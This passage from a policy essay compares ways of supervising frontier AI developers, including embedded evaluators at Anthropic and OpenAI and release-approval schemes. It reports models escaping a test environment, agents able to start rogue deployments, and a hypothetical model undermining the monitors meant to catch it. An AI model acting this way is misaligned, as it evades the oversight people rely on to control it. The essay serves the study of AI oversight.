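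The duty to disclose "major" decisions is the weakest point for the timing problem. The developer would be the first to judge whether a change will make a system much more capable, which is nearly the same judgement as choosing a tier. If the developer wrongly thought a change was minor, officials might not hear about it until the next regular report. With reports every 90 days and launches every 27 days, three launches could take place between reports.

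The paper also leaves open what powers the government should have. Its examples range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 couldn't replace approval, because officials would learn about a dangerous model without being able to stop it.

### What a supervisor learns before the launch

Outside testers who receive a model just before release spend part of their short testing period on basics, such as learning how the model behaves and what the developer has already tested. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

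A supervisor who had been based at the developer for months would already know much of this. They could test checkpoints during training, read the records of earlier failures and ask engineers about anything odd. When the final version arrived, they would still have to check what had changed since the last checkpoint and test the finished safeguards. What they learned from one model would also help with the next, especially if the developer had built the second by training the first further.

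METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic gives a sense of how much staff time supervision might take. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic launched four models during those eleven weeks, but METR wasn't there to judge whether they were safe to release. A supervisor who also had to do that would need a bigger team.

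Placing ten resident supervisors at each of five to ten companies would take 50 to 100 people. By comparison, it would take 80 people to give a 30-day review to each of 60 cases a year from three companies. If releases doubled, the reviewers' workload would double too, but the resident supervisors' workload would probably grow more slowly because much of what they already knew would still apply.

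### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. These embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and use its internal systems. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). They also have company computers, office space, and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

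Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. For the same reason, it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

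That right matters in practice. When METR studied AI research at the company, it could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted evidence. However, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators verify safety commitments, report incidents and assess both training and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

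### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and study whether training encourages this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that one run, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

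Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about unreleased models, which a release gate also leaves out.

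Apollo has agreed not to publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an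 employee's.

No assessor at either company has the power to block a release. If Apollo found after two months that OpenAI's training rewarded sabotage, it could warn OpenAI and eventually publish a report, but OpenAI could launch the model in the meantime. At its recent pace, OpenAI will launch models four or five times during Apollo's four months.

### Why a check at release can come too late

Developers often deploy models internally well before release, and a requirement for approval before release has no effect during that period. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment. The Cato Institute says recent escapes of this kind involved internally deployed models.

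Internal use can also affect later models. In an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a model has aims its developer didn't intend, and the company uses it to train new models or watch for security breaches. By the time an authority reviewed it, the model might already have influenced the next one or weakened the systems meant to catch it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether four companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR judged that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

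METR designed the exercise to assess companies at intervals, regardless of what they were releasing. A regulator could easily do the same. But if the law gave it power only over releases, the regulator could find a dangerous internal model and be unable to stop the company from using it. Congress would have to extend the regulator's power to internal deployment.

### One schedule, three arrangements

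Suppose a developer finishes something new every 27 days, close to the typical gap for OpenAI. It finishes a flagship model, A, on day 0, a smaller model, B, on day 27, and a new tool for A on day 54. All three are harmless. On day 60, a checkpoint of the next flagship, C, turns out to be far better at hacking than A. Employees start using C on day 65, and the developer wants to launch it on day 81. Competent testers would find that C is too dangerous to release. In this example, a full test takes 30 days under every arrangement, and testing can always start without a wait.

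| | Approval of each model | Approval of the release process, with spot checks on one release in five | Continuous supervision with a power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside test of C | Day 81 | Day 81, if the authority picks it | Day 60 |
| End of the outside test | Day 111 | Day 111, if the authority picks it | Day 90 |
| Delay to each harmless release | 30 days | 6 days on average | None |
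| Chance that C comes out without an outside test | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Main failure | Delay, with no view of internal use | Missing one dangerous model | Capture by the firm |

If an authority has to approve each model, it refuses C on day 111. But it first sees C 16 days after employees started using C, and it has delayed each of the three harmless releases by a month. Sorting releases into tiers would shorten the waits for B and the tool but wouldn't let the authority see C earlier.

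Under the second arrangement, the authority examines how the developer tests its models and who inside the company can halt a launch. If it approves that process, the developer can release models without individual approval, except that the authority picks one in five at random for a full test before launch. The developer's tests may well catch C. If they have a blind spot, though, the developer will repeat the same mistake with every model, and on average four dangerous models would be released before the authority tested one. The authority could test the models most likely to be dangerous more often, but it would need a quick way to identify them, as it would with tiers.

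Approving a process also assumes that people know what a good one looks like. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. An authority could confirm that a developer had followed its procedures without knowing whether they worked.

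Continuous supervision does best on this schedule. The supervisors test C from day 60 to day 90. They hold its launch for the last nine days while they check the final safeguards, and then stop it. A, B and the tool go out on time because the supervisors examined them during development. But if the supervisors have power only over releases, they still can't stop employees from using C on day 65.

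### When the supervisor gets too close

This depends on the supervisors being willing to say no. People who share an office with engineers for years may come to see the company's habits as normal and hesitate to spoil a launch their colleagues have worked on for months. If one team supervises all the releases, its leniency affects each one.

The trials already show some of this pressure, even though the assessors had no power to block anything. METR let companies leave its spring assessment silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. It also disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such judgements. METR runs on donations and took no payment for its autumn study at Anthropic, so the pressure probably comes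 from its need for access rather than money.

A law could guarantee supervisors access, but someone would still have to employ them. One proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities firms, as an example of regulation that draws on industry expertise and keeps pace with its industry. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a version in which every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules but could appeal against its decisions to a government agency and then to a federal court. Lawfare acknowledges the fear that the industry would capture such a body, but argues that carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the agency could prevent this.

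Moving supervisors to a different company every year or two would also help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them fast. As a less disruptive protection, a visiting team could give a second opinion on models like C by repeating the most important tests between day 60 and day 90, which needn't add any delay. The visitors would need nearly as much access as the resident supervisors, and developers have so far given that level of access to very few outsiders.
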